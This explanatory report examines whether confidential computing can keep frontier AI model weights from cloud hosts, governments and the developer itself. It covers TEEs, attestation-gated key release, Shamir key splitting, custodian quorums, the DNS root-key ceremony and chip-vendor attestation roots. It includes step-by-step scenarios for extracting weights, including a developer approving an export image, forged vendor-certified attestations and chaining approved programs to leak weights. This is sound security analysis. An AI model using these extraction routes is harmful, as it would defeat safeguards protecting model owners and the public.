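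NVIDIA is also enlarging the protected domain. Its documents on Blackwell limit a domain to eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack from the next generation, as a single domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A Rubin rack could hold a model several times larger than Kimi K3. Given how long eight-GPU support on Blackwell took to arrive, developers should wait for independent tests before relying on the Rubin rack's protection.

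Even with racks of this size, a training run on 512 GPUs would need eight racks, and a run on 10,000 GPUs would need 139. The developer would have to connect many protected domains over a network and make sure that each was running approved software.

Some frontier developers also use Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic uses both alongside NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA's protection depends on processors, keys and firmware in its own chips, so it doesn't cover TPUs or Trainium. Other accelerators can have TEEs, and Gu and colleagues cite research designs for several types. Google and Amazon would have to provide equivalent parts for their chips, including an attestation that outsiders can check. But they usually run the data centers that house those chips, so the company that the TEE is meant to keep out would also have designed it. By contrast, when a developer rents NVIDIA GPUs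 from Amazon, NVIDIA designs the GPU's TEE and Amazon runs the data center.

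## Why does confidential computing shield a cloud tenant but not an owner under legal order?

A developer that rents GPUs is a tenant on someone else's machines, and confidential computing protects it from the company that runs them. Its design relies on the tenant to protect its own secrets, so the tenant chooses the software that runs in the TEE and sets the rule for releasing the data key. If a court orders the tenant to hand over its weights, the tenant can use those powers to comply.

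### Who can get at the weights

Three parties usually have a stake in a hosted model: the company that owns it, the company that provides the machines, and the user who sends prompts. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a "Trust Dilemma" among them. The owner fears that the host will copy the weights, the user fears that either company will misuse the prompts, and the host fears that its tenants will run malicious code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use a threat model in which each party treats the other two as attackers, and an attacker controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the operating system, network and storage.

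The table applies this to the weights. It draws on their paper and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which sets out what each party controls. NVIDIA's list omits the chip vendor, so the vendor's row follows *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential workloads on Kubernetes, a common server-management system.

| Party | What it controls | Does the design keep it from the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | The host machine, network and storage, and whether the model runs at all | Yes, unless it also runs the KMS |
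| Chip vendor | The hardware, its firmware and the keys behind attestation | It never receives the weights, but everyone else has to trust it |
| Model owner | The software image, the approved measurements and the key policy | No |
| User | The prompts, and what happens to the answers | Yes |

NVIDIA acknowledges that this arrangement doesn't protect against a malicious software image from the model provider or a compromised administrator of the key-release system. The first risk mainly concerns users, whose prompts such an image could steal. But the model owner supplies the image and often runs the key-release system too, so a legal order could force the owner to exploit either weakness.

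### An order to the cloud company

Suppose a developer rents servers from a cloud company and keeps its KMS in its own building. A court orders the cloud company to hand over the weights. An engineer there copies the model's files from storage and the confidential virtual machine's memory, but gets only ciphertext from both. When she tries to read the GPU's memory, the firewall blocks her.

She could also start a modified copy of the virtual machine, with a line added to save the weights to disk. But the change would produce a different measurement, so the developer's KMS would not send the data key. The cloud company can truthfully tell the court that it has only encrypted files.

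Amazon's cloud business, AWS, takes much the same position in *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*. AWS says it can respond to legal requests only where it has the technical ability, and that encrypted content is useless without the keys. It also tries to redirect requests for a business customer's content to the customer. The US Department of Justice similarly advised prosecutors in 2017 to approach the business before its cloud provider unless there are special circumstances. A government that starts with the host will therefore probably end up dealing with the developer.

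The host may still be able to do more than hand over files. Computer Weekly notes that the US CLOUD Act doesn't make companies surrender encryption keys, but that Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can compel "technical assistance" in accessing data. AWS says that nobody can log in to its Nitro servers or read a customer's memory on them, and that its own staff cannot bypass these restrictions. But AWS designed Nitro, so a government could ask it to design a way in. *C8s* trusts the cloud company as the physical host of the chips, but not the software the company uses to manage virtual machines, so its design does not protect against an order to tamper with the hardware.

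Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that ordering a cloud provider to write decryption tools could be unconstitutional in the United States, for two reasons. Customers who encrypt their data and use confidential computing can reasonably expect privacy even on rented machines, and forcing the provider to write the tools would probably be compelled speech. A developer ordered to write software that exports its weights could also try the compelled-speech argument.

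### An order to the developer

Now suppose the court sends its order to the developer. The developer's KMS checks that the attestation carries a valid signature, then applies a simple rule:

release the data key if H(image) ∈ A

where H(image) is the measurement of the software image in the TEE and A is the list of measurements that the developer has approved.

The developer's engineers take their usual serving software and add a function that writes the decrypted weights to an outside disk. They build a new image, calculate its measurement and add that to A. Then they start the image on a genuine confidential server. The CPU and the GPU sign attestations that correctly identify the software and settings. The KMS finds the measurement on its list and sends the data key. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, and the new function copies them out. Copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would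 take about 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection.

Every check in this sequence worked as intended. The developer also has quicker options, such as editing the KMS policy to skip attestation or approving a TEE in debug mode, which lets someone outside monitor the program as it runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a TEE in debug mode can decrypt the weights, someone can probably decrypt them outside the TEE. But the new image would work even if the KMS required a valid attestation for every request, because the developer decides which attestations the KMS accepts.

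Attestation can't show whether the developer acted freely. The measurement depends only on the bits of the software, so it is the same whether the engineers wrote the export function willingly or to avoid contempt of court. *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* describes attestation as evidence for a decision that someone else makes. That evidence protects the decision-maker from being misled about what a remote machine is running. A developer under a legal order hasn't been misled, because it knows what the new image does and approves it anyway.

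Confidential computing can stop a company from reading its users' prompts, as Cohere's *Security Model* describes, because the user's own software checks the attestation and can withhold the prompts. When the technology is used to protect weights, the developer checks the attestation.

### Keeping the weights from their owner

Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline two ways to prevent the owner of an especially dangerous model from accessing its weights. One of them takes effect only when training ends.

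The simpler option is to train on well-guarded but ordinary servers, encrypt the finished weights for use in a TEE, and immediately destroy the plaintext. To do that, the developer has to find every unencrypted copy. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are complete sets of weights that let a run resume after a crash. A 70-day run like the one planned for A.X K2 would produce 70 checkpoints if it saved one a day. There may be more copies on test servers, in researchers' storage and in backups.

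Nobody outside the company could be sure that it had destroyed every copy of the weights. Attestation might show that a deletion program ran on a particular server, but it can't rule out that someone had already copied the files elsewhere. The company can also read the weights until training ends, so an order that arrived late in training would obtain a nearly finished model. A court could also order the company to preserve its copies.

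Confidential training would keep the weights from existing in plaintext outside the TEE. The TEE would generate the encryption key and the model's random initial weights, update the weights at every training step, and release checkpoints only as ciphertext. At frontier scale, this would take many connected TEEs.

The developer's staff would also have to work differently. Engineers often step in during training to find the cause of a crash, inspect the weights or change the code. *INTCC* (2026) describes this interactive work as incompatible with the fixed, attested software of a TEE. It cites practitioners at the software company Red Hat, who warn that ordinary debugging can expose data to the people a TEE is supposed to exclude. *INTCC* proposes letting untrusted people run commands inside the TEE under a security policy that limits what they can do.

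The draft SL5 standard is stricter. Training, fine-tuning and research into a model's inner workings would all take place inside its isolated zone, and every program would have to be tested and signed before it ran there. Thiergart and colleagues warn that even approved programs could leak weights when combined. For example, researchers might be allowed to run one program that sums a row of W and another that sets a chosen weight to zero. The top row, (2, −1), sums to 1. After they set the second weight to zero, the row sums to 2, so that weight must have been −1. By repeating this, they could recover the whole table.

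Thiergart and colleagues write that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. They see promise in hardware that attests to the sequence of operations, and in allowing only operations verified to be safe both alone and in combination.

Even if a developer solved these problems, it would still want to update its software, and whoever approves updates can approve one that exports the weights. The developer could make A, the list of approved images, permanent before training begins. No order could then make it add an image, but it couldn't remove one either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which a thief runs a retired image with a known flaw and uses the flaw to obtain the weights. The defence is to withdraw that image's access to the key, which a permanent list would prevent. A government could then exploit the flaw as easily as a thief. Few companies would want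 to run a commercial service on software they can never repair. The alternative is to give someone outside the company a say in which images it approves.

### Is anyone doing this?

No frontier developer is known to have trained a model from scratch using confidential computing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities. The paper reports that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to bring it to the systems that serve models to customers. Current efforts focus mainly on serving models. The paper includes the design of secure systems for initial training only in its list of suggested projects.

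The nearest known case is further training of an existing model. Verma and Drean (2026), of the confidential computing company Tinfoil, mention work with Workshop Labs to train Kimi K2-Thinking further on several Hopper GPUs in confidential mode. The project is evidence that some training can run in a TEE. But Moonshot AI had already published the model's weights, so the project didn't test whether a developer can create a model without ever having access to it.

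Gekker and colleagues also propose a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and do all the calculations needed to run it. The device would have no general-purpose software that could copy the weights out. A developer under order couldn't extract them by approving a new image, because the hardware would block the export. But the proposed chip would only run models, so the developer would have to train the weights elsewhere and load them. An order could still cover any plaintext copy left over from training. The complete device is probably several years from production, and they cite estimates of 18 months to four years for the tamper resistance alone.

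### Would outsiders notice a compelled change?

A developer could publish its code and invite outside auditors, hoping they would expose any change a government forced it to make. In *Move fast, make shit*, a Google engineer who works on confidential computing makes a similar argument about cloud hosts. The engineer sees the technology as a way to make hosts unable to comply with "blind subpoenas", and says hosts should sign their software so that a special build for one customer stands out, publish each version a couple of weeks before using it, and release the source code. The engineer reasons that a non-authoritarian government can't make a company publish false statements, so an audit could catch a forced change.

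Auditors would also need to know that the running software matches the published code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which several parties compile the same source code and check that they get the same program. They warn that if only one party controls the build, the others can't be sure what it has added.

These measures are most useful when customers keep using the altered software. Carrying out an order to export the weights takes only one machine for less than half an hour, and no customer has to connect to it. The auditors would examine the versions the developer published, which need not include the export software. The developer could program its KMS to accept only published images, but it could also remove that restriction. Even if the auditors discovered the export, the government would already have the weights.

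Secrecy rules weaken the argument further. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that companies are legally barred from disclosing that they have received a British technical capability notice. The Google engineer adds that companies sometimes agree to delay publishing security fixes, so a gap in the published code may look innocent. A government might not mind publication anyway, since studying a finished program is slow and expensive, and it could ask for a change that looks like an ordinary bug. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that attestation can't guarantee the absence of backdoors, so it calls for more openness about the code.

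Auditors have a better chance against compelled alteration, such as when a company is ordered to weaken the safeguards in software that customers use every day. They might have weeks to find the change, and exposing it could still prevent harm. Companies may also have legal grounds to resist. ACLU's *How Malicious Software Updates Endanger Everyone* says that US law enforcement would probably use a technical-assistance order to demand a malicious update, and that companies have no clear legal obligation to provide the update.

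### What the developer gains

Confidential computing makes it harder to take weights without the developer's knowledge. If the weights are on an ordinary rented server, a government could have them copied from memory by serving a secret order on the cloud company or recruiting one of its technicians. If the server uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) and the developer runs the key management service (KMS), the government has to approach the developer, find a flaw in the software or attack the hardware. A developer that receives an order can challenge it.

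Confidential computing matters most for a developer that rents GPUs abroad, because the developer no longer has to rely on a foreign cloud company to resist its own government. A government that can enter the data center could still try a physical attack.

A TEE also reduces the number of people who can leak the weights. An intelligence service could bribe or threaten administrators of the host, its storage or its network, or data center and support staff, but a TEE prevents all of them from reading the weights through their normal access. *C8s* also treats the workload provider's own operators as untrusted, which in this case would mean the developer's server staff. That leaves mainly the people who approve software and set the key policy, a group small enough for the developer to vet closely. The draft SL5 standard would require two people to authorize critical operations on protected models,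 so a spy would have to recruit both. A court, however, can order the company to hand over the weights, and the company can then instruct both people to comply.

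## Can release rules and shared custody take the keys out of the developer's hands?

A court order to a developer doesn't directly bind people at other organizations. Those people could act as custodians, holding parts of the key that decrypts the developer's weights, or votes on which software may receive it. If the developer needed their help to decrypt the weights, it could truthfully tell the court that it couldn't do so alone.

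### How a key reaches a TEE

Under attestation-gated key release, a KMS sends a key only to a TEE whose attestation matches an approved measurement. The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic works like this:

1. The TEE starts and generates a fresh pair of keys. The private key stays in its memory.
2. The chip signs an attestation that contains the measurement of the software and the TEE's new public key.
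3. The TEE sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the KMS.
4. The KMS checks the signature and looks for the measurement on its list of approved images.
5. If the measurement is there, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the TEE's public key and sends it back.
6. The TEE recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

The public key has to be inside the attestation because the untrusted host carries the messages. Otherwise the host could substitute its own public key and read the reply. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* has the same requirement.

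Several people can change the outcome without breaking any cryptography.

| Stage | Who can change the outcome | How |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the data key | Whoever generates it | Keeps a copy and never needs the KMS |
| Building the image | The engineers who write and compile it | Add a function that exports the weights |
| Checking the attestation | Whoever runs the checking service | Accepts a false attestation, or one from a TEE in debug mode |
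| Comparing measurements | Whoever edits the approved list | Adds the image that exports the weights |
| Releasing the key | Whoever edits the key's policy | Allows decryption without a TEE |

Some designs involve more people. In NVIDIA's version, a separate service supplies the "known-good" measurements, so editing its records has the same effect as editing the list. *C8s* can place a proxy in front of a customer's existing KMS. The proxy checks each TEE, and the KMS checks only the proxy, so anyone who can replace the proxy's software and get the KMS to accept the replacement can get the keys.

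The approved list matters most because a developer has to add to it with every software update, while the other stages could be locked down and rarely touched again. The engineers' export function is also useless until someone approves the image that contains it.

A developer can do without a KMS. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for running safety tests on a model inside a TEE, the developer itself checks the TEE's attestation and encrypts the model for that TEE's public key. This works well when the developer wants to keep its weights from an auditor's machine. It doesn't help against a legal order, because the developer still decides which TEE to trust.

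### Splitting a key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The program that splits the key picks a random slope, say 5, and uses the line

f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 17)

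where "mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The holders receive f(1) = 12, f(2) = 17 ≡ 0 and f(3) = 22 ≡ 5. The secret is f(0), and the first two holders can find it by following the line back one step:

f(0) = 2·f(1) − f(2) = 2·12 − 0 = 24 ≡ 7

The first holder knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. Any secret from 0 to 16 fits that point with the right slope (a secret of 3 needs a slope of 9, for example), so one share reveals nothing about the secret. To require three holders, the program adds an x² term, because it takes three points to determine that kind of curve. Real systems replace 17 with a far larger number.

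Whoever splits the key holds all of it at that moment. A developer that wanted to say it had never held the key would have to split it inside a TEE or a hardware security module, or have the holders create their shares jointly.

Something also has to put the shares back together. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for running AI models in a way that outsiders can check, spreads the shares of a private key across a network of KMS machines. Each machine sends its share only to a TEE that passes attestation, and the TEE then rebuilds the whole key in its memory. An attacker who broke into that TEE would get the whole key without having to break into any of the KMS machines.

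*Dstack* (2025) describes an open-source system for confidential computing that derives all its other keys from a root key. Either every KMS machine has an identical copy of the root key, or the machines hold Shamir shares of it. A buyer should ask which arrangement a service uses, because with identical copies, compromising a single machine exposes the root key.

### Using a key without reassembling it

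Threshold decryption avoids rebuilding the key. Each holder does part of the calculation with its own share, and someone combines the results.

The numbers from the last example also work here. Let the secret 7 be a private wrapping key, with g⁷ as its public key. To wrap a data key, a program picks a random number r, computes c = gʳ, and masks the data key with (g⁷)ʳ, which equals c⁷. Unwrapping it therefore requires c⁷. The first holder computes c¹² and the second computes c⁰, and the rule for combining shares becomes

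(c¹²)² ÷ c⁰ = c²⁴ = c⁷

The last step holds because the powers of g in this example repeat every 17 steps. The holders have unwrapped the data key without anyone computing the 7.

*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) uses the same idea to fit a survival model to lymphoma data from several sites. Every site must contribute a partial decryption before anyone can decrypt a combined result. The results matched those from unencrypted data to within two trillionths.

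With threshold decryption, the holders must take part in every decryption, so they can log each request and refuse the next one. This is very useful for a service that decrypts many separate records, but it helps less with weights, because a single successful request yields a data key that decrypts the whole model. The holders could still protect later models that have different data keys. They should also encrypt their partial results with the TEE's public key, or whoever combines them will learn the data key too.

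### Sharing the power to approve software

Splitting the key among custodians achieves little if their machines send key shares to any TEE on a list that the developer controls, so the custodians also need a say in what goes on the list.

*Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) describes Microsoft's software for services that several organizations govern together. The members vote on which versions of the code may join the service, and by default a proposal passes with a strict majority. They can adopt other rules, such as giving some members a veto. If the developer had a veto, neither it nor the custodians could approve software alone.

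But the members can also vote to change the voting rules, unless the existing rules forbid it. The service splits a recovery key among its members, and Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* explains that they can vote to reduce the number of shares needed for recovery to as few as one. An order to a majority of members could therefore make them remove the protections for everyone.

Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* describes a similar arrangement for dstack, in which a blockchain contract stores the approved measurements. For commercial use, Phala recommends five to seven signers from at least two organizations, with approval from at least two-thirds of the signers, such as four of six. The group of signers and a waiting period after approval are optional. Without them, one administrator can change the approved measurements immediately.

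Even the recommended version may not restrain a developer acting under an order. If the developer employs four of the six signers and another company employs two, the arrangement meets Phala's guideline, but the developer can still approve any image by instructing its own four signers.

*Securing Enterprise Applications and AI Pipelines with Attestation Gated Secure Key Release* (Gururaj, 2025) describes a product from the security company Fortanix that can require approval from a quorum, as well as a valid attestation, before it releases a model's key. Tools for shared control are already on sale. In all these products, the customer has to decide who can approve the release of a key.

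### How many custodians should have to agree?

If too few custodians have to agree, a government can easily compel enough of them. If too many have to agree, the developer may lose access to its own model. Suppose there are five, a government compels each one independently with probability 0.2, and any three can release the key. The chance that it compels at least three is

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058

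or about 5.8%. If each custodian is also unavailable 5% of the time, three or more are unavailable about 0.1% of the time, and the developer can't get the key. The table shows how the two risks change with the threshold.

| Custodians needed | Chance that enough are compelled | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
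| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 23% |

Requiring three of five custodians to agree looks much better on both counts than relying on a single custodian. Requiring only two of five is more exposed to compulsion than a single custodian, because the government has more people to try.

Requiring every keyholder to take part in decryption has already failed for experts in cryptography. In the International Association for Cryptologic Research's 2025 election, three trustees each held part of the decryption key. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee lost his part, and the association had to nullify the election. Its statement, reproduced in the mailing list post *When your security is too secure*, called it "technically impossible" to obtain the result. A developer could give a court the same answer only if it had also lost the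 use of its model. For the new vote, the association chose an arrangement in which any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result.

The 5.8% figure depends on the custodians being compelled independently, which is unlikely if they are all in one country. The same law would apply to all five, and a ruling against the first would make it easier to compel the rest. If there is a 20% chance that the government compels all five, and otherwise it compels none, the chance of losing control of the key is 20%, the same as with one custodian. It is still 20% if only three of the five are in that country, since three are enough. If the custodians were in three countries, with at most two in each, and the governments acted independently, the chance would be about 10%.

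Custodians can also become unavailable at the same time. A pandemic, a war or an airline strike could keep all of them away from a site they have to visit in person.

### What happened to the internet's root key

The best-known example of shared custody is the root key for the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into server addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can check DNS answers, and the chain of signatures starts with this single key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, manages the key through its IANA team.

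IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outsiders to take part before anyone can use the hardware security module that holds the key. The seven come from separate organizations and can't be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, which maintains the root zone. Another seven people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them are needed to recover it. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

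About every three months, ICANN brings the participants together for a key ceremony, in which they follow a script to produce the next set of signatures. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* links to the scripts, logs, photographs and independent audits, which anyone who suspects misuse can examine.

The physical safeguards against ICANN using the key on its own are less strict than this suggests. The smart cards that activate the hardware stay in a safe at ICANN's facility, according to IANA slides hosted by RIPE NCC (2020), Europe's registry of internet addresses. Each outsider takes home only the mechanical key to a deposit box inside that safe. The cards' PIN is no obstacle either, because IANA's public policy sets it to 11223344 for all of them.

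In February 2020, a safe lock failed the day before an ICANN ceremony. Kühne's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* reports that drilling the safe open took about 20 hours. Then the pandemic stopped the outsiders from traveling. In a March email, IANA's Kim Davies raised the possibility of drilling open their deposit boxes. Sergey Myasoedov replied that using the cards without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the system.

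ICANN found a gentler solution, in which four of the outsiders, one more than the threshold, handed over their credentials and ICANN staff stood in for them. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that its board approved the plan, that seven people attended in person, and that the outsiders took part by video. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year. IANA had revised its rules to allow this.

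Everyone involved seems to have acted openly and for a good reason. But the episode shows that ICANN could operate the key without the outsiders in the room, either with their cooperation or by drilling open their boxes. Domain Incite reported that the outsiders assigned to the California facility lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States. But both of ICANN's facilities were in the United States, so a US court could order ICANN to open a safe in California without serving an order abroad.

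*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, an alternative from a 2008 US government consultation, would have given several organizations fragments of the root key itself. That is closer to what a developer would need. Custodians of weights should keep their shares on their own premises, because the developer could be ordered to hand over any share kept in its safe.

The root key is also easier to protect than weights in one respect. It signs public records, so others can notice a false signature, and ICANN can revoke and replace the key, whereas a developer can't revoke a copy of its weights. ICANN switched to a new key in October, and JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, gives January 11, 2027 as the date for revoking the old one.

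### Who could be a custodian of weights?

No frontier developer appears to have given outsiders a share of its keys, so there is no established group of keyholders to choose from. An auditing firm would have experience with confidential reviews, but the developer would be paying it. A rival developer would understand the software best but would benefit from delaying a competitor's updates. A cloud company has the staff for the job, although it may also store the encrypted weights and sell services to the government. A university or non-profit might be more independent, but few could review complicated software at short notice. A government institute could help stop thieves and foreign spies, but it would be a poor choice for resisting its own government.

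Besides checking the signature, custodians would need to use a reproducible build to confirm that the source code matches the measurement on the request, then look for any way the image could send out weights. They could also ask the developer whether it was acting under a legal order, but a secrecy rule might prevent it from answering truthfully.

Approving software updates is much harder than attending a key ceremony. The holders of the root key follow a script four times a year, whereas a developer that updated its serving software twice a week would need about 100 approvals a year. With that many requests, custodians would probably start approving updates without reading them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a well-designed program for loading and running models could serve many different models and might not need frequent changes. Keeping that program small would help the custodians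 more than adding a sixth custodian.

Limiting what each approval covers would also help. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) describes a custody scheme in which each approval is valid for only one operation. Custodians of weights could similarly approve one image for a fixed number of machines. The scheme still fails once an attacker controls enough parties to meet the threshold, because the system can't distinguish a forced approval from a willing one.

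The custodians would also face legal pressure. A government could order them to surrender their shares or approve an image, and those who refused could be fined or jailed for contempt. The government would then face three court cases instead of one. That may still be valuable, because three organizations with separate lawyers have more chances to challenge an unlawful order. But a government with a lawful order would probably win eventually.

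### Do delays or permanent rules help?

Phala recommends waiting 24 to 72 hours between approving a change to the list and putting it into effect. If a court ordered the developer to approve an export image, the developer's lawyers would have up to three days to seek a stay. Outsiders could also see the pending change on the blockchain. They would see only a measurement, which doesn't reveal what the software does, but if the developer normally published its source code, an entry without matching code would look suspicious.

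A delay is useful only if someone can stop the change in that time. A government that has already won its case can wait three days. The delay can also make theft easier, because Phala applies it to removals as well as additions and allows no emergency exceptions. If a developer discovered a serious flaw in an approved image, the KMS would keep sending keys to that image for another one to three days, which is ample time for a thief to copy the weights. A better rule would delay additions and let custodians remove an image at once, although a custodian could then interrupt the service by removing a working image.

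Microsoft's *KeyReleasePolicy interface* explains that an Azure customer can mark a key's release policy as immutable, after which nobody can change it. A developer could then truthfully say that it was unable to add an image for that key, but, as with the permanent list in the previous section, it also couldn't remove an image later found to be flawed.

An immutable release rule has to be strict from the start, because the developer can't correct it later. The sample policy in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* requires a confidential virtual machine of a certain type that complies with Azure's standards, but it doesn't specify which software the machine must run. If a developer made that sample immutable, anyone with permission to request the key could still start a suitable machine with software that exports the weights.

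Even a strict permanent rule covers only the key it is attached to. An order could still reach a data key that the developer had saved elsewhere, or an unencrypted checkpoint from training. The developer would also rely on Microsoft to enforce the rule and run the attestation service behind it. Microsoft lets customers who don't want to leave their keys with Azure connect outside hardware, which they can unplug at any time to stop all operations that need the key. A custodian, rather than the developer, could hold that hardware, but unplugging it has no effect on data keys that have already left it.

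### Once the key is in a running TEE

After a TEE receives the data key, it can decrypt the weights and serve the model without further approval from the custodians. Even if all five resigned, the machines already running would keep serving the model until someone restarted them. The custodians have the most control before the model starts, and a commercial service may run for weeks between restarts.

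The custodians also can't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running software or the hardware. If the system rebuilds a shared private key inside the TEE, as EigenAI's does, the attacker may also get that key and could then decrypt anything else encrypted to that key.

The custodians also have no say when a government compels the developer to run the model for it. The approved software processes the government's prompts as it would any customer's, and its measurement doesn't change, so the custodians receive nothing to approve.

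The developer could give the five key holders a continuing role by writing the software to shut down unless three of them renew their approval every day. If they learned of a compelled use of the model, they could then withhold their approval. But the developer's entire business would also shut down within a day if any three of them refused or lost their keys.

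## Can the chip vendor's attestation be trusted against a state?

A KMS can identify a remote machine only by its attestation. If a government could forge one, the KMS would send the data key to a computer with no TEE, and the custodians who approved the software would not notice. Attestation-gated keys and shared custody therefore both depend on the attestation root, the chip vendor's top signing key. A government might get a false attestation by ordering the vendor to help or by attacking a chip.

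### From the chip to the vendor's root

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organization. To check an attestation, a KMS verifies the chip's signature, then the certificate for the key that made it, then the issuer's certificate, and so on until it reaches a root certificate it already holds. The vendor signs the root certificate with the root key itself, so nobody else vouches for it.

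Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's certificate chain has five certificates. NVIDIA fuses a Device Identity Key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. That key certifies the attestation key, which the GPU derives when it starts. Two more certificates, one for the authority that provisioned the chip and one for the GPU model, link the device's certificate to NVIDIA's root certificate.

AMD's chain is shorter. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a chip that signs its attestations with a key called the VCEK, which the chip derives from a secret fused into it and its firmware version. A signing key for the chip's product family certifies the VCEK, and AMD's root key certifies the family key.

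The VCEK changes with the firmware version so that a chip running old, flawed firmware can't pass for an updated one. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, set out the calculation, which in simplified form is

seed(v) = H(seed(v + 1))

where v is the firmware version, H is a one-way hash and seed(255) is the root seed fused into the chip. Firmware version 10 receives a seed that the chip has hashed 245 times, and it can't work backwards to the seed for version 11. Anyone who has the root seed, however, can calculate the key for every version.

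An Intel server derives a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from secrets in its processors and uses it to certify a separate key that signs the attestations. According to Intel, one of two intermediate authorities issues the PCK's certificate, and Intel's root authority certifies both intermediates.

### What each vendor controls

| | NVIDIA | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device certificates | Certifies each GPU | Certifies each server's PCK | Certifies each chip's VCEK |
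| Firmware | Signs it | Signs it, along with the software that produces attestations | Signs it |
| Withdrawing trust | Runs a live certificate-status service | Publishes revocation lists | Can withhold a certificate for a chip or firmware version |
| Checking attestations | Publishes reference values and runs a checking service | Supplies certificates and patch data that customers can store locally | Supplies certificates for customers to check |

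NVIDIA offers a cloud service that examines a GPU's evidence and returns a signed verdict. A developer that uses it relies on NVIDIA's judgement as well as its certificates. NVIDIA also collects the GPU's unique identity and the customer's IP address, which could help a government locate a developer's machines. A developer can avoid the service by checking attestations itself, but still needs reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

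Customers can't always add a root of their own. Some NVIDIA systems have an extra security chip that checks firmware before the main processor starts. NVIDIA certifies all of these chips under its own root and doesn't support certificates from anyone else.

### What could a government order a vendor to do?

There appears to be no public order requiring NVIDIA, Intel or AMD to forge an attestation or sign altered firmware, though a secrecy rule could hide one. Any account of what such an order could achieve therefore relies on inference from the vendors' powers.

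A government would usually find it simpler to order the developer to hand over its weights. It might go to a chip vendor instead if it didn't want the developer to know, or if the developer had given control of its keys to custodians abroad.

Suppose a government has obtained the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key from the developer's cloud company. It then orders Intel to certify a key pair that the government's engineers generated on an ordinary computer. The engineers write an attestation that reports the measurement of the developer's approved image, add a public key of their own, and sign it with the certified key. The KMS finds a valid chain to Intel's root and a measurement on its list, so it encrypts the data key with the engineers' public key and sends it to them. The KMS still checks that H(image) is in A, but the government supplied that value. One false certificate would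 be enough to get the data key released, without cooperation from the developer or any custodian.

The KMS would normally require an attestation from a GPU as well. The government could order NVIDIA to provide a false one, but it might not need to, because researchers have already passed off a real attestation from a GPU in another computer as coming from their own.

A vendor could sign altered firmware that runs on genuine chips but misreports which software is running or lets the host read protected memory. On an AMD chip, the VCEK depends on the firmware's version number rather than its contents, so an altered build with the current number would probably produce attestations that look normal. On an NVIDIA GPU, the change would probably show up as an unfamiliar hash in the attestation, but NVIDIA also signs the list of acceptable hashes and could add the new one. A developer that kept its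 own list would see the addition, but ordinary updates also bring new hashes, and the developer can't read the source code behind them.

A vendor might also hold secrets that a government could demand. The owner of a server with several processors can register it directly with Intel, which then stores the server's root keys. If the owner registers it indirectly, Intel discards the keys once it has derived the public key it needs. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) states that TEE vendors know either a machine's attestation key or the secret behind it. If that is true of the keys Intel stores, a government that obtained them could sign attestations as if it were those servers. Each certificate has a flag showing whether Intel kept the keys, so a developer could have its KMS reject servers whose keys Intel holds.

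AMD holds something similar for cloud companies that don't want attestations to identify individual chips. For each enrolled company, AMD keeps a seed from which it derives signing keys that replace the chips' own. An order to hand over one seed could affect many machines, but a developer could accept only attestations signed with the chip's own key.

Finally, a government could order a vendor to revoke genuine certificates. The KMS would then refuse to send keys to the developer's real machines, and the model would go out of service as those machines restarted. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises a customer whose GPU certificate has been revoked to stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. A developer that ran its own KMS could switch off the revocation check, unless it had made its release rule permanent.

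All three vendors have their headquarters in California, so the US government could serve orders on all of them. Other governments might target a vendor's local operations. For its network switches, NVIDIA keeps one signing authority at headquarters and others for its manufacturing facilities. If it certifies GPUs in a similar way, a country with such a facility might be able to pressure the authority there.

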